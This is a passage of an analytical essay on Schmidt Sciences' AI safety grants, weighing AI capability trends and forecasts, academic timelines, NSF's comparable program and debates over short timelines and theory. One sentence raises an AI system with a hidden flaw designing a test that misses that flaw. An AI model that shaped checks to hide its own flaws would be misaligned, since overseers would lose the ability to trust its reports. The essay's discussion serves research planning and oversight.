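| 89 days | 17-fold | 71-fold | about 5,000-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 23-fold | 512-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |

As an illustration rather than a forecast, a 16-hour horizon that doubled every four months would reach about 8,200 hours after three years, or four years of one person's full-time work. At the slowest rate in the table, it would reach less than five months of work, and at the fastest, 40 years. A funder who relied on any one of these figures would be assuming that exponential growth continues far beyond the data.

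METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and one of Anthropic's models had already reached that level in the spring. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. This changes the timeline only slightly, because at a four-month doubling time, a 20 percent lower horizon means that each level of ability arrives a little under six weeks later.

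Benchmarks show the same speed more directly. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Fourteen months later, a model scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A team that started an 18-month project on such a test at its launch would still have had four months of funding left. Safety tests don't always saturate this way, because a more capable model isn't necessarily more honest, but their tasks can become too easy to reveal anything.

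A three-year project from the 2026 call that starts this autumn will end in autumn 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about halfway through that project, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026).

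Other forecasters expect to wait much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving this century. The institute's definition requires AI to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could automate AI research well before then. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in appearing close to their goals. Informed people put the date anywhere from 2028 to mid-century, which is too wide a range to plan a grant around.

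### The academic calendar

The university admissions calendar is hard to speed up. Most US computer science departments take doctoral applications in December, and students start the following autumn. A professor who wins a grant in summer 2026 and recruits a new student for it will probably wait until autumn 2027, when a three-year grant has two years left. According to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, the US Department of Energy wants to cut the time to a doctorate from six or seven years to four. A student who starts in 2027 and takes six years will finish in 2033, after the grant has ended.

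Professors get around this by assigning their current students or by hiring postdoctoral researchers, who can start at any time of year. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) allows grantees to pay both. But Schmidt Sciences funds a long project as a series of one-year gifts, and the later ones are "not assured", so a university may hesitate to offer a three-year job. Schmidt Sciences will pay several years of a researcher's salary in advance where the law or the university requires it. For a university outside the United States, a check of its charitable status can delay the start of the project by up to 90 days.

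Most AI researchers post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so peer review delays their careers more than the spread of their findings. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, submissions closed on 15 May in 2025, decisions came out on 18 September and the conference met in December. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have doubled once between the deadline and the decisions. Recruitment is a more serious delay, which a funder can shorten by choosing existing teams.

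### The National Science Foundation's program

NSF ran a comparable program, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), shortly before Schmidt Sciences began its own. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, with grants of up to $800,000 for three years or $1.5 million for four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant toward the program. In one round, NSF gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each, compared with $370,000 in Schmidt Sciences' first round.

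The difference in money for research is smaller than these averages suggest, because NSF did not cap indirect costs. At a university that charges indirect costs at 50 percent of direct costs, an $800,000 NSF grant leaves about $533,000 for the project. Under Schmidt Sciences' 10 percent cap, a $593,000 grant would leave about as much. NSF's money was also more secure, because NSF planned to award standard grants, which commit the funder for the full term, whereas Schmidt Sciences decides each year whether to continue funding.

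NSF demanded rigorous evidence for any claim of safety, from experiments, mathematical proof or both. Its applicants had to define the safety of the whole system precisely and list the conditions under which it would hold. This was easiest for machines that engineers can describe with equations. Suppose a neural network drives a car at speed *v* and the brakes can slow the car at a rate *a*. The car can stop in time as long as the gap to the obstacle ahead is at least

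*v*²/(2*a*).

A car traveling at 20 meters per second and braking at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. A simple supervisor can let the network drive while the gap is larger and apply the brakes before it shrinks to 40 meters. The proof that the car will stop in time uses facts about the car and none about the network, so it still holds when engineers replace the network. The supervisor can still fail if a camera misjudges the distance. One of NSF's grants went to Princeton for a more sophisticated supervisor, which monitors autonomous robots and intervenes when necessary.

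A conversation with a chatbot has no quantity like the gap to the next car. Of the 11 projects, only one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois were clearly about AI that generates text or other content. NSF had published its call two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. By the time of Alur's workshop in February 2025, most of the program's researchers still came from control theory and related fields, and the organizers invited specialists in language models to broaden the discussion. (Sharon Li and Huan Zhang, who both work on projects in Schmidt Sciences' program, took part.)

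NSF also ruled out research on protecting systems from adversaries, which would have excluded Kolter's project on attacks and Tramèr's on prompt injection. It funded more durable results about a narrower class of systems, while Schmidt Sciences funded work on the systems that companies were releasing. NSF has since archived its call, so even the longer-term program gave applicants only two deadlines.

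### If transformative AI is near

Some people think AI could transform the economy and research within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing nonprofit Apollo Research, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) what developers would do if AI began to replace their researchers that soon. He argued that a plan for that situation shouldn't depend on major scientific breakthroughs. He was not writing about Schmidt Sciences, but his argument counts against a grant that delivers its main result in 2029.

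Clark puts the chance that AI can build its successor alone at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. If a result is worthless after that point, a one-year project that ends in autumn 2027 has roughly a 70 percent chance of finishing in time, and a three-year project has at most a 40 percent chance. The three-year project's result would have to be worth at least 1.75 times as much to justify the same money. For someone who puts the chances at 3 and 10 percent, 1.08 times as much would be enough.

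A team can release a tool in the first year of a three-year project and improve it over the next two, but this calculation assumes that nothing is published until the last day. Because the payments are annual, Schmidt Sciences can also adapt a project every year as models change. A funder can also start small. The Department of Energy's program on AI for science made mostly nine-month grants in July and followed them with 12 three-year projects.

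Hobbhahn's concern is still a good reason to reject proposals that would produce nothing useful before the third year, but it is a weaker reason to stop making three-year grants. A funder who assumed that AI would automate research by 2028 would have few results if automation took until 2040.

### Theory that needs more than three years

Other critics want more patience. Vanessa Kosoy, whose alignment research ARIA helps to fund, argued in *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018) that the field needs a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Experiments on today's systems can't by themselves establish the behavior of much more capable ones, because extending the results to those systems needs its own justification. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in 2022 that many research plans avoid the hardest part of the alignment problem, which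 he expects to appear when a system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas and its good behavior doesn't. Both wrote about the field in general, before Schmidt Sciences had an AI safety program.

The program has leaned toward work on current systems from the beginning. Belinsky, who led it at the time, said the first round should solve problems in "the current systems that people use today", according to COINTURK FINANCE's *Eric Schmidt Funds $10 Million A.I. Safety Research Initiative*. The site is a minor finance outlet, but the remark fits the projects he announced. The 2026 agenda has more room for theory. Its questions include which theoretical predictions about what models learn hold in practice, and what limits a weak supervisor can prove on the risk from a stronger system. But the program still asks applicants for concrete experiments and baselines, which a mathematician may not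 have for years.

Annual review is a particular problem for this kind of work. Suppose a team has a 10 percent chance each year of finding the theorem it is looking for. Its chance of success is 27 percent over three years and 65 percent over ten. But 90 percent of such teams will have no theorem after the first year, and a funder who judges them by that result would stop funding nearly all of them. Schmidt Sciences measures progress against the goals in each team's own proposal, so a theorist can propose smaller steps, though this helps only if those steps lead toward the theorem.

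In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that ten-year theory projects can be worth starting even if AI is close to automating research. He says AIs could take over an unfinished agenda and quickly complete what would have taken people decades, provided people had already developed it far enough to give the AIs a sensible direction. On this view, a three-year grant for theory can be worthwhile even if it ends long before the theory is complete.

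The best reply to the theorists is that long isolation from experiments has its own risks. A theory can be correct about an idealized agent but explain little about the systems people build. Much early work on alignment studied agents with explicit goals, but companies then built systems that first learned to predict text. A theorist who has to compare a result with a real model every year may find out sooner that the assumptions don't fit. Such comparisons don't help with Kosoy's problem of how to extrapolate, and some mathematics needs ten years of uninterrupted work, which Schmidt Sciences' program isn't set up to support.

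### Methods that outlast models

Schmidt Sciences' answer is that its grantees can produce methods that remain useful after the models they start with become outdated. The program's stated goals include trustworthy AI "resistant to obsolescence from fast-evolving technology". Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures are good examples of such methods, since applying them to a new model takes much less work than developing them did.

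Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the reliability study, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades because organizations adopt even very capable technology slowly. If they are right, there should be time to use such methods, because a three-year grant is short compared with the period in which hospitals and banks will need reliable tests. Narayanan has a grant from the program, but the argument is about AI in general.

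The grants also train people, who can adapt to new models more easily than a benchmark can. If 70 percent of them leave for industry, as the estimate for new doctorates suggests, companies gain employees who know how to build a valid test, but the public loses some independent expertise. When a method's inventor joins OpenAI, the method still works, but one fewer outsider can apply it to OpenAI's models.

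One objection to these grants is that if AI systems can soon do three years of academic research in a week, they could develop better measurement methods themselves, and the grants would have provided only a short head start. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that people build AI that does alignment research and concentrate on checking its work, which he expected to be easier than doing the research. The plan depends on people having good ways to check, and they can't simply ask the same AI to supply them, since a system with a hidden flaw might design a test that misses that flaw.

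So far, people still seem to be needed to check the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This is only two cases, and newer models may do better. Even so, Kirgis and colleagues could identify the failure only because the people judging the answers had worked on the questions for a long time.

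This favors three-year projects that develop a test for automated AI researchers and have it independently validated before it is needed. Such a test would be useful whether automation arrived in 2030 or 2050. A project that started this autumn would end after OpenAI's target of March 2028, so the team would have to release a working version within its first 17 months for the test to be ready by then.
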